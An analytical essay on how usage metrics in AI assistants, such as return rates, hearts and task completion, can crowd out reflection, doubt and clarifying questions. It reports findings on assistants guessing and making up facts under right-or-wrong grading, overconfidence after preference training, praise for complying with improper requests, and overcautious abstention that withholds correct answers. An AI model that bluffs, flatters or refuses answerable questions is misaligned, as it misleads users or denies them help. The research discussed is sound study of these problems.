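# How engagement and task-completion metrics in deployed AI assistants can crowd out activities they cannot score

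## Which numbers judge a deployed assistant, and how do they reach its behaviour?

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI judge them partly by usage data. These assistants use large language models to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. The companies record people's conversations, ratings and return visits, and which suggestions people kept or undid. From these records, the companies work out how long people talk, whether they come back, whether they approve and whether they got their task done. They use these figures to help decide how the next version behaves.

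Such figures capture some uses better than others. A programmer who asks for a function, accepts it and comes back the next morning has produced several countable events. A person who spends an evening working out what to do about an ageing parent has produced fewer, and it is hard to tell from them whether the evening was well spent. If a company trains and selects its assistant on countable events, then thinking, learning and exploring a subject could lose ground without anyone deciding that they should. This is plausible, but one could say the same of almost any metric, so it matters exactly which numbers companies use and how they use them.

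### What the log holds

An engagement metric measures how much or how often people use the assistant. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* describes engagement as the time people spend using Claude and how often they return, and warns that neither necessarily correlates with being helpful. An analyst can compute session length, messages per user and days active from just a user identifier and a time stamp on each message. Engagement metrics can also use on-screen events. For a shopping assistant, *SkillChain* (2026) measures how many seconds a user stays on the page with the answer, and the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end of it.

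The return rate, or retention, is the share of users who come back within a set time, which varies a great deal. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a data-analytics assistant, counts a user as retained only if they return exactly seven days after their first recorded day of use, so someone who comes back on days six and eight does not count. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, looked for activity on Meta AI between days 8 and 14. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, also at Meta, trained a model to predict whether a user starts a new session within six hours. Someone who opens an assistant once every Saturday would count as returning under the seven-day measure but not under the six-hour one.

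A task-completion metric measures whether a request was finished. It relies on an event that indicates completion, such as a user accepting code or a support case being closed, and programming has good ones. The code-editor company Cursor tracks whether users accept suggestions from Tab, its autocomplete tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports two measures for Cursor's coding model, Composer: whether an edit persists in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Persistence is a stricter test than acceptance, since a programmer can accept a bad edit and delete it later.

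Even when task completion is well defined, a metric based on it leaves things out. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gave assistants tasks from simulated users who also wanted to be helped in particular ways, and scored the tasks and these needs separately. In one comparison, the self-doubting user had the highest average task score of any persona, 78.7, and the lowest average score for needs, 37.1. Simulated users are an imperfect guide to real ones, but a gap that large means a task-completion score could be high while a whole class of people gets the wrong kind of help.

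An approval signal is a user's direct judgement of a reply, such as a thumbs up or down, an emoji, or a choice between two replies. These signals are the closest the log comes to recording users' opinions, but they provide very limited evidence of them. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. The hearts were concentrated in emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end the conversation.

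A company can also use a model to derive events that its logs don't record. At Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, used classifiers to check users' later messages for signs that they had gained an insight, committed to a change, agreed or complained. They used these signals alongside logged message length, abandoned sessions and returns. What a company can count therefore depends partly on how much it is willing to have a model read and how far it trusts the model's reading.

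### From a number to a behaviour

The most direct route is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies and the developer's software scores them, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Sometimes the score comes directly from the usage log. Cursor computes the reward for Tab from the suggestions users accept, and Jackson and colleagues turn users' responses to Composer into reward quickly enough to ship a retrained version about every five hours.

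Often, though, the event is too rare or comes too late to score each new reply a model writes in training, when no user is present to react. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preference or behaviour, and use its prediction as the score. Han and colleagues built theirs from a million examples of real traffic. Each example held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the user had tapped a heart or 0 if not. Because hearts were so scarce, the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. The model estimates the probability that a candidate reply in a given conversation will get a heart. The labels don't distinguish a reply that annoyed the user from one so absorbing that the user forgot to react, since both get a 0.

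A developer can also combine many predictions. The model that Zhu and colleagues deployed makes 39 of them, and a candidate reply's score is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{V}_w(s) = \sum_i w_i \, \hat{v}_i(s)$$

Here $s$ is the conversation including the candidate reply, $\hat{v}_i(s)$ is the predicted probability of behaviour $i$ (such as the user returning within some number of days, or complaining), and $w_i$ is the weight the developer puts on it, which is negative for behaviours like complaints. A behaviour outside the list has no term in the sum, so training can raise or lower it only as a side effect of optimising for behaviours that do.

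Metrics also reach an assistant's behaviour through selection. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the metrics. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ only in the version they got, apart from chance differences. *Sports Agent* reports a comparison without randomisation. The day-seven return rate was 2.39 times as high in October 2026, after an upgrade, as it was in July, but the sporting calendar and the mix of users may also have changed, so the upgrade may not explain the whole increase.

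When a company ships the version that wins a comparison, it also ships that version's other behaviours. Suppose one candidate asks users fewer questions than the other and has a slightly higher return rate. If the company picks it for the return rate, its assistant will ask fewer questions, even if nobody looked at how many each version asked. Companies can also choose between versions using approval signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests that compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

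A/B tests are slow and use up traffic. In the programme that Li and colleagues describe, each readout takes seven days, and a typical experiment can settle only a handful of the comparisons that teams want. They therefore used predicted engagement to rank candidates before any user saw them. Over 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the raw prediction of six-hour returns got the direction wrong 31 times. A corrected score, which also accounted for whether the candidate was more or less capable than the model it would replace, was never wrong about the direction. That is a good result, but the score was checked against the engagement change in the A/B tests, so it shows that the score predicts engagement, not that the engagement was worth having. Reward models can also rank candidates before release. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual heart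 rates across ten versions of the model, and proposed blocking any release whose predicted rate fell.

Developers can also use a metric to guide changes to the product around the model. A conversation with a deployed assistant typically starts from a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer writes and the user usually does not see. Changing it requires no training. Li and colleagues used their predicted-engagement score both to tune system prompts and to choose between training checkpoints, the saved states of a model partway through training. Developers can tune buttons, menus and notifications in the same way. They can also make product changes that work against a metric. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which shorten the sessions if they work.

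### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

A developer's target is what it wants from the assistant, such as benefit to the user, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Very few developers would say that they want long sessions for their own sake. OpenAI says its target is for people to leave ChatGPT having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks a proxy, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the reasoning that they come back to what is useful.

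Companies have an ordinary reason for settling for a proxy such as return visits. Zhu and colleagues want to know whether Ash relieves depression. A standard questionnaire can measure this, but people tire of surveys and drop out of them, while software logs return visits automatically.

A proxy can track its target well for years and then stop once somebody rewards it. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern's popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail in 1902.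 People handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats were soon seen around the city, and some residents began breeding rats for the income. When the scheme ended, they released the rats.

John and colleagues call the general pattern "proxy failure", in which the proxy improves under optimisation while the target stalls or gets worse. Two of their points apply to assistants. The failure is often partial, so a metric that has drifted from its target may still be useful. It also doesn't require deliberate cheating like the rat breeders'. Selection on an imperfect proxy produces the same drift even when the things being selected have no intentions, such as candidate replies in training or candidate versions in an A/B test.

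El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Roughly, the top-scoring options are still decent if the proxy is always off by a little, but if it is occasionally off by an enormous amount, hard optimisation selects those cases.

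### What crowding out means here

An unscored activity is a valuable use or behaviour that an assistant's metrics either miss or count as a fault. It may be something the user does, such as deliberating, learning or exploring without a set goal, or something the assistant does, such as voicing doubt, asking a question, disagreeing or offering an unusual idea. Training and selection act on the assistant directly, but they affect the user's activities only indirectly, by making the assistant better or worse at supporting them. A fall in users' deliberation is also harder to detect than a fall in the number of questions an assistant asks, because much deliberation happens away from the screen.

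A student who wants to work a problem out needs an assistant that holds back the answer. In *PersonaChatBench*, assistants gave simulated users the kind of help they wanted less fully when the users asked for hints first (75.3 on average) than when they asked for a demonstration (86.6). This was true of all 20 assistants. The gap may have nothing to do with metrics, since hinting could simply be harder than demonstrating.

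Crowding out is a fall in an unscored activity caused by rewarding a scored one. A low level of the unscored activity is not enough to show crowding out, since the activity may always have been rare. The idea comes from the study of incentives, and *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces it to work such as Steven Kerr's paper on the folly of "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

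Psychologists use "crowding out" for a different claim, that paying people for an activity weakens their own motivation to do it. In the early 1970s Edward Deci paid some students a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Once the pay stopped, those students played with the puzzles in their free time less than students who had never been paid. Researchers still argue about how general the effect is. With assistants, the rewarded activity increases and a neighbouring one declines, without anyone paying the user and without anyone's motivation having to change.

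### Forty minutes about a job

Suppose a user spends forty minutes discussing with an assistant whether to leave a job. The assistant asks what a good year would look like, says it cannot judge how secure the new employer is, and points out that two of the user's reasons contradict each other. The user closes the window undecided and makes a good decision a week later while out on a walk.

| Metric | What it records |
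|---|---|
| Session length | Forty minutes, which is high |
| Sessions with at least three turns | One more |
| Another message within ten minutes | Yes after each reply, except the last |
| New session within six hours | No |
| Return on day seven | Yes only if the user, new that evening, opens the assistant on that exact day, for whatever reason |
| Task completion | No accepted output, no closed case, no decision |
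| Thumbs or emoji | Most likely nothing |

(The ten-minute rule is one of the signals that Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tried on Meta's social chatbots.)

None of these numbers records the decision, whether it was a good one, or whether the conversation contributed to it. The evening does score well on some of them, but for reasons unrelated to its value. Forty minutes of flattery or of going round in circles would have produced the same session length. An assistant that brought the user to the same clarity in fifteen minutes would have scored worse on time, while one that said "take the new job" at minute ten might have earned a completed task and a thumbs-up. Engagement and task completion conflict here, so the behaviour a company ends up encouraging depends on which number it optimises, and how hard.

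Companies do say they want conversations like this one. OpenAI says that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 to study the guidance people seek. It treats the meaning of good guidance, and how to measure it, as open questions.

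## Why does reflective or exploratory use leave so little trace?

The user who spent forty minutes talking to the assistant about a job made the decision a week later on a walk, where the assistant's log could not record it. The results of much reflective and exploratory use also occur outside the log. A company could solve part of this problem by waiting longer before measuring results, but most of it would remain however long the company waited.

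### Benefits outside the log

Delayed feedback is a problem even when the outcome is easy to observe. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes the feedback in shoppers' behaviour as "inherently sparse and delayed", but a shop can at least check for a purchase. When a conversation ends, the system in that paper notes whether the user eventually bought something, and uses the note in place of the reply the user never wrote. A conversation about leaving a job has no purchase that a system could use in this way.

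If a company lengthened its window from six hours or seven days to a year, it would catch only the occasional user who came back to say that the new job was going well, because most people have little reason to report back to software. The benefit appears in the user's life, and some of it consists of things that didn't happen, such as a contract the user never signed. Even if the company learned how the job turned out, it would struggle to tell how much one conversation had contributed, since the user had presumably also talked to friends and taken time to think.

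### No finishing point

A request for code is finished when the code runs. Someone thinking something over may stop because the matter feels settled or because they were interrupted, and the log looks the same in both cases. Developers therefore have no completion to count, and their rules for detecting failures can mistakenly flag ordinary exploration.

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from a mainstream Chinese assistant. To find unhappy users, it flags messages that closely resemble the previous query or arrive too soon for the user to have read the reply. A language model then checks the flagged cases. These rules are sensible for someone who wants a fact, but a person trying to work out why they dread Mondays may ask nearly the same question three times because the question is changing. The rules could wrongly flag that person as unhappy, and whether the language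 model corrects the error depends on how well it interprets the conversation.

Follow-up questions are also hard to classify. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts a request for information missing from the last reply as negative feedback. The scheme also has a "no feedback" label, so an annotator has to decide whether a follow-up question is a complaint or just curiosity. The shopping paper groups users who change the topic with users who abandon the task, although changing the topic is most of what someone does when exploring without a set goal.

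### What silence means

Search engines faced the problem of interpreting a user's silence before AI assistants did. A search engine's log shows an abandoned query when the user neither clicks a result nor searches again. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may do neither because they can read the forecast on the results page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. Engineers initially read abandoned queries as a sign of dissatisfaction, as Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) recall in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*.

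The three Google researchers sampled queries from one week in 2008 that had no click and no further query within 24 hours. They took 400 mobile and 400 PC queries each from the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each from China. They then judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need by itself. The shares that could have been good abandonment were large:

| Country | Mobile | PC |
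|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds, because they include queries the researchers marked "maybe" and nobody asked the searchers whether they were satisfied. The researchers judged that the results page Google actually returned clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of the potential cases on PCs and 70% on mobile phones. A search engine would still be wrong to count many of these departures as failures.

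Success is harder to judge in chat than in search. A researcher can infer from a query such as "1 USD in GBP" what would satisfy the user, and can check whether it was on the results page. But a researcher could read all forty minutes of the conversation about the job and still not know whether it had helped.

Users who give up often leave without comment, so a company can't simply treat silence as success. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), when a conversation goes wrong, users most commonly end it without explaining what they wanted. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of the conversations ended straight after a poor reply to the complaint. One cautious response is to give silence no score, as *Learning through Discernment* (2026) does when it uses reactions to train a small model. Its scoring instructions class silence, and moving on without comment,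 as no clear verdict. This avoids a wrong label, but it also means that a conversation that ends quietly has no influence on training.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the ambiguity into a formula:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on satisfaction, for instance by copying the reply, and $Y$ is 1 if the log shows a copy. A zero here is as ambiguous as a missing heart on Meta AI. If a share $p$ of users are satisfied and a share $t$ are inclined to copy, and the two are independent within one kind of conversation, the chance that a user who copied nothing was satisfied is

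$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

How much a company can learn when a user doesn't copy a response depends on the kind of conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users are satisfied whether they ask factual questions or have open-ended conversations. If half of the people asking factual questions are inclined to copy a good answer, 40% will copy one, and 67% of those who don't will have been satisfied. Not copying is then mild evidence of failure. If only 1% of people in open-ended conversations are inclined to copy, 0.8% will do so, and 79.8% of the rest will have been satisfied, so the company learns almost nothing when a user doesn't copy. If it still measured success by copies, factual answers would look fifty times as successful as open-ended conversations, even though users were equally satisfied with both.

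Wang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates, for each reply, whether the user was satisfied and how inclined they were to act. They prove that it removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are right, which is hard to check without already knowing who was satisfied. They tested it on datasets with known preferences and simulated the users who don't react. They also assert, without measuring it, that people rarely copy open-ended replies, though this seems likely.

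### Feedback in real chat logs

Users sometimes react to a reply, but seldom with the feedback buttons. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes (0.16%), compared with 10,337 repeated queries and 4,773 rephrased ones. These users had volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical. Other actions are more common than button presses but harder to interpret. For example, someone who shares a reply may admire it or want to complain about it.

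Written reactions are more plentiful. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback on an earlier reply, nearly all of it negative. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the assistant for complying with improper requests. Using the content of complaints to improve a model helped on short, human-written test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

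A company with millions of conversations needs software to read these reactions, and current models recognise good reactions more reliably than bad ones. Hong and colleagues tested whether 26 models could predict if a user had reacted well or badly, using equal numbers of each. The best model without special training, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time but identified only 61.5% of the bad reactions. All 26 models were biased towards predicting good reactions.

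Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that researchers have underrated written feedback. They had two models revise replies that real users had criticised, with and without access to the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the revision made with the criticism fixed the problem, they asked another model which revision was better. It chose the fixed reply 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Some of what looks like noise in the feedback may therefore be error in the judging. The success rates on real conversations are approximate, though, because human annotations agreed only weakly with the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed.

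This is good news for feedback about fixable faults, but I would not expect it to extend far into reflective use.

Before the experiment, the researchers set aside feedback that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Only 47.9% of the feedback remained. In a conversation about whether to leave a job, nearly all the useful feedback is specific to the user. The method also misses users who go away to think without replying, because it relies on what they write after the assistant's reply.

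### Two per cent of traffic

Suppose that reflective conversations make up 2% of an assistant's traffic, and that a new version lowers their success rate by 10 percentage points, from 70% to 60%. (These numbers are invented too.) If nothing else changes, the overall success rate falls by

$$0.02 \times 10 = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

A rise of 0.3 points in the other 98% of conversations would more than offset this, so the new version would win the comparison.

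A company could find the drop if it looked for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an overall drop of 0.2 points from 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, an A/B test would need roughly 800,000 conversations for each version. Detecting the 10-point drop among reflective conversations alone would take only about 350 reflective conversations for each version, or about as many as occur in 18,000 conversations of all kinds. But the company would have to decide to separate out the reflective conversations, and it would need a way to measure their success. Dislikes are too rare to provide one. At the rate Hong and colleagues found, the 800 reflective sessions in a sample of 40,000 would produce about one dislike.

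### When thinking gets a bad rating

Reflective use can produce a weak signal or none. It can also produce a negative one, because thinking takes effort and people sometimes give lower ratings to responses that made them think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, looked for ways to stop people from accepting an AI's bad advice. They showed 199 participants, recruited online, pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. In one of the six conditions, participants had no help. In two, they saw a simulated AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the other three, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

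Those three designs significantly reduced, but did not eliminate, overreliance, which here means following a wrong suggestion when one would have chosen better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and found them harder to use and less trustworthy. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs than others did.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found a similar split in introductory physics courses at Harvard. Their 149 students each attended one polished lecture and one active class, on different topics. In the active class, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solutions. In the lecture, they followed along as the instructor solved the problems. For each topic, both formats used the same handouts and solutions,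 and the researchers assigned students to a format at random. After each class, students filled in a survey and took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. Compared with the lectures, the active classes raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations and lowered students' feeling of having learned by 0.56.

Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. The researchers think that students mistook the effort for a sign that they were learning badly, when it was a sign that they were learning well. Students who knew more physics beforehand were better at judging how much they had learned. If the same is true of people using assistants, those who know less about a subject will give less reliable ratings.

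Effort doesn't always put people off. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar trial with 146 medical students. Interactive sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56, as much as the active classes at Harvard had lowered it. These students discussed each question for only a minute or two and had met team-based teaching the year before, and either may have made the effort more agreeable. Other results fall between these two. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) describes a small randomised comparison in which 39 students answered the questionnaire. The active version was associated with more knowledge but no more satisfaction. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’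 negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little, though those classes may have differed in other ways.

### From classrooms to chat assistants

Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Deslauriers and colleagues studied a chat assistant, and trials in which people learn with one are a more direct test. The meal task had a right answer, which career decisions seldom have. A 30-second wait is also cruder than a good question, which a user who opened the assistant to think may welcome. The Harvard students had not chosen the active class, but they also could not easily leave it, whereas an irritated user can close the window or switch to another company's assistant. The same irritation could therefore affect usage data more than it affected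 the surveys.

Participants in the two experiments gave their opinions, so the results are most relevant to approval signals. The experiments did not measure whether people who gave a low rating came back less often, so they provide little evidence about return rates.

Opinions can also change with time. In a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why active learning feels worse than it is. By the end of the semester, over 65% of the students reported that their view of its effectiveness had significantly improved. There was no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds without the talk. A thumbs-down records the first reaction, and a week-long A/B test is too short to detect a change of opinion that takes a semester.

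## Why can doubt, a question or an unusual idea cost an assistant points?

People sometimes give low marks to help that makes them think. An assistant can also lose points for admitting that it doesn't know, asking what the user meant, or suggesting an unusual idea. The reason is different in each case, and sometimes the low score is right.

### Why guessing pays

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The usual rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule rewards bluffing. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, a guess earns $q$ points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever the model has any chance of being right. Students answer every question on a multiple-choice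 exam for the same reason.

Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts. A developer can add a separate test for made-up facts, but that test will have little influence if the headline scores all reward guessing.

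Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, while "I don't know" still gets 0. The average value of a guess is then

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. For a model that is 60% sure, a guess is worth 0.6 under the usual rule but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under the new one, so it should say "I don't know". A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its guess is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Setting $t$ to 0 gives back the usual rule.

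Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how the choice of rule could affect what a developer ships. They gave four leading models the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The researchers then scored the same replies in two ways:

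| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score if an error costs 1 | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they judged by accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they deducted a point for each error.

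Task-completion metrics use data from deployment rather than benchmarks, but they can create the same incentive to guess instead of admitting doubt. If a customer-service assistant admits that it can't tell whether a refund is due, the case stays open, whereas a confident wrong answer may close it. The incentive is weaker if the metric reflects errors found later, as Cursor's does by measuring whether an edit stays in the codebase.

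### Do models act on a stated penalty?

Telling a model the penalty for an error does not guarantee that it will be cautious enough. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded even less to penalties. They almost never declined to answer, even with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. Still, on a very hard exam, answering only when a model's reported confidence justified the risk raised the scores of all ten models compared. GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, though a model that declines every question also scores zero.

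Models make some use of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence was low, even when the prompt stated no threshold. This confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question did. GPT-4o, at least, seems to have a policy about when to answer, but it is harder to get a model to change its policy when the stakes change.

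A rise in abstention can also come from the wording of the prompt and have little to do with the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

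Training can make a model more responsive to the number. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a technical reason why earlier attempts failed. In a common training method, the model answers the same question several times, and the software rescales each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are right and score 1, and half are wrong and score −1, rescaling leaves the rewards unchanged. If the wrong answers score −9 instead, rescaling still produces 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect on training.

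He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, to keep training stable. When they raised the stated accuracy target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This was still well short of the 90% target, but the results show that a single model can learn to adjust its caution to a stated target.

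A model can be too cautious. One that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would be useless. When Moon's models had to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so a 91% abstention rate meant withholding many correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid making up facts by abstaining when it is uncertain. But some users then miss out on an answer that would have been right.

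How sure an assistant should be before it answers also depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a wrong guess about an acronym with a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. An assistant that was as cautious about acronyms as it should be about the lift would be tiresome to use. Users rarely say how sure they want the assistant to be, so it usually has to infer this from the question.

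### Do people prefer a confident answer?

The argument about guessing doesn't extend to human raters, who don't apply a fixed scoring rule, and the evidence that they penalise doubt is mostly indirect. It comes from how models behave after preference training, in which developers adjust a model using people's choices between replies. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, can amplify overconfident language. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues that language models tend not to express uncertainty.

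On 500 multiple-choice questions, Moon found that the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 9.3 percentage points wider after preference training than after the previous stage, in which models learn from example replies. We would expect this if raters liked confident replies, but it could also happen if they chose replies for their content and the training made the model more certain as a side effect. Moon compared models that other teams had already trained, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

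There is also some evidence that preference training helps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the confidence preference-trained models state in words is often a better guide to their accuracy than their internal probabilities. Such a model could be overconfident by one measure and still give a useful answer when a user asks how sure it is.

Even if raters mark down hedged answers, they may sometimes be right to. Someone who asks at what temperature water boils at sea level doesn't need to hear that the assistant could be mistaken. And if every reply carries a warning, the user can't tell from the warnings which replies need checking. To learn whether raters undervalue doubt, a developer would have to compare ratings of hedged and confident replies separately for questions the model usually got right and questions it often got wrong.

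### Asking before answering

Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for clarifying questions either, and assistants seem to ask few. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label the turns in conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns, and assistants in 2%. Users also asked follow-up questions about 16 times as often as assistants did. In 45% of their turns, assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which can let them cover several interpretations without asking which is right.

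The 2% figure is less striking given that people who played the assistant in another dataset the researchers studied also clarified in 2% of their turns. The difference in follow-up questions is more informative, because users in that dataset asked only 1.7 times as many as the people playing the assistant. But the datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

Misunderstandings in WildChat tended to come in runs. Users corrected or restated a request in 12% of first turns, and after one such turn the chance of another was 30%. An early question from the assistant might have prevented some of these runs, though other requests were probably hard and would have gone badly anyway.

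Shaikh and colleagues tested when models ask questions. They trained a model to predict from a user's request whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up, and used its predictions to choose 1,740 real requests, only some of which seemed to call for a question. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 behaved as the researchers wanted on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but on only 2% of the others. When the researchers used the predictions to decide when to prompt a small Llama model to ask, its overall score reached 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the unprompted models.

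So even a small model can ask a question when prompted. However, the prediction model was only modestly better than chance, and a question would not have helped with every request that led to a correction. Developers have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones may ask more questions.

These results show how often assistants ask questions, but not that ratings are the reason. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that ratings could be responsible. Raters usually see the conversation so far and rank several possible next replies. A direct answer looks complete at that point, while the benefit of a question appears only after the user replies.

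Suppose ten people ask when the football season starts. Six mean American football and four mean soccer. An answer about American football satisfies six of them immediately. Asking "Which kind of football?" could satisfy all ten, but only after another exchange. If the ten rated only the first reply, most would choose the answer over the question, because the six who meant American football would already have what they wanted.

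Zhang and colleagues propose instead that raters wait for one more exchange before scoring the conversation. A direct answer then gets credit for the share of users whose intended question it answers, and a clarifying question gets credit for the share who receive the right answer after replying. In the football example, the clarifying question scores ten and the direct answer scores six.

The researchers trained three small models on these preferences and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. Compared with the usual one-reply ratings, the new method improved the match between the models' answers and the answers users wanted by 4–5%. In a separate comparison, it made models 3% more accurate at judging when a question was necessary. However, a language model simulated the users, and the answer each user wanted was set in advance, whereas a real person making a career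 decision may not know what they want until somebody asks.

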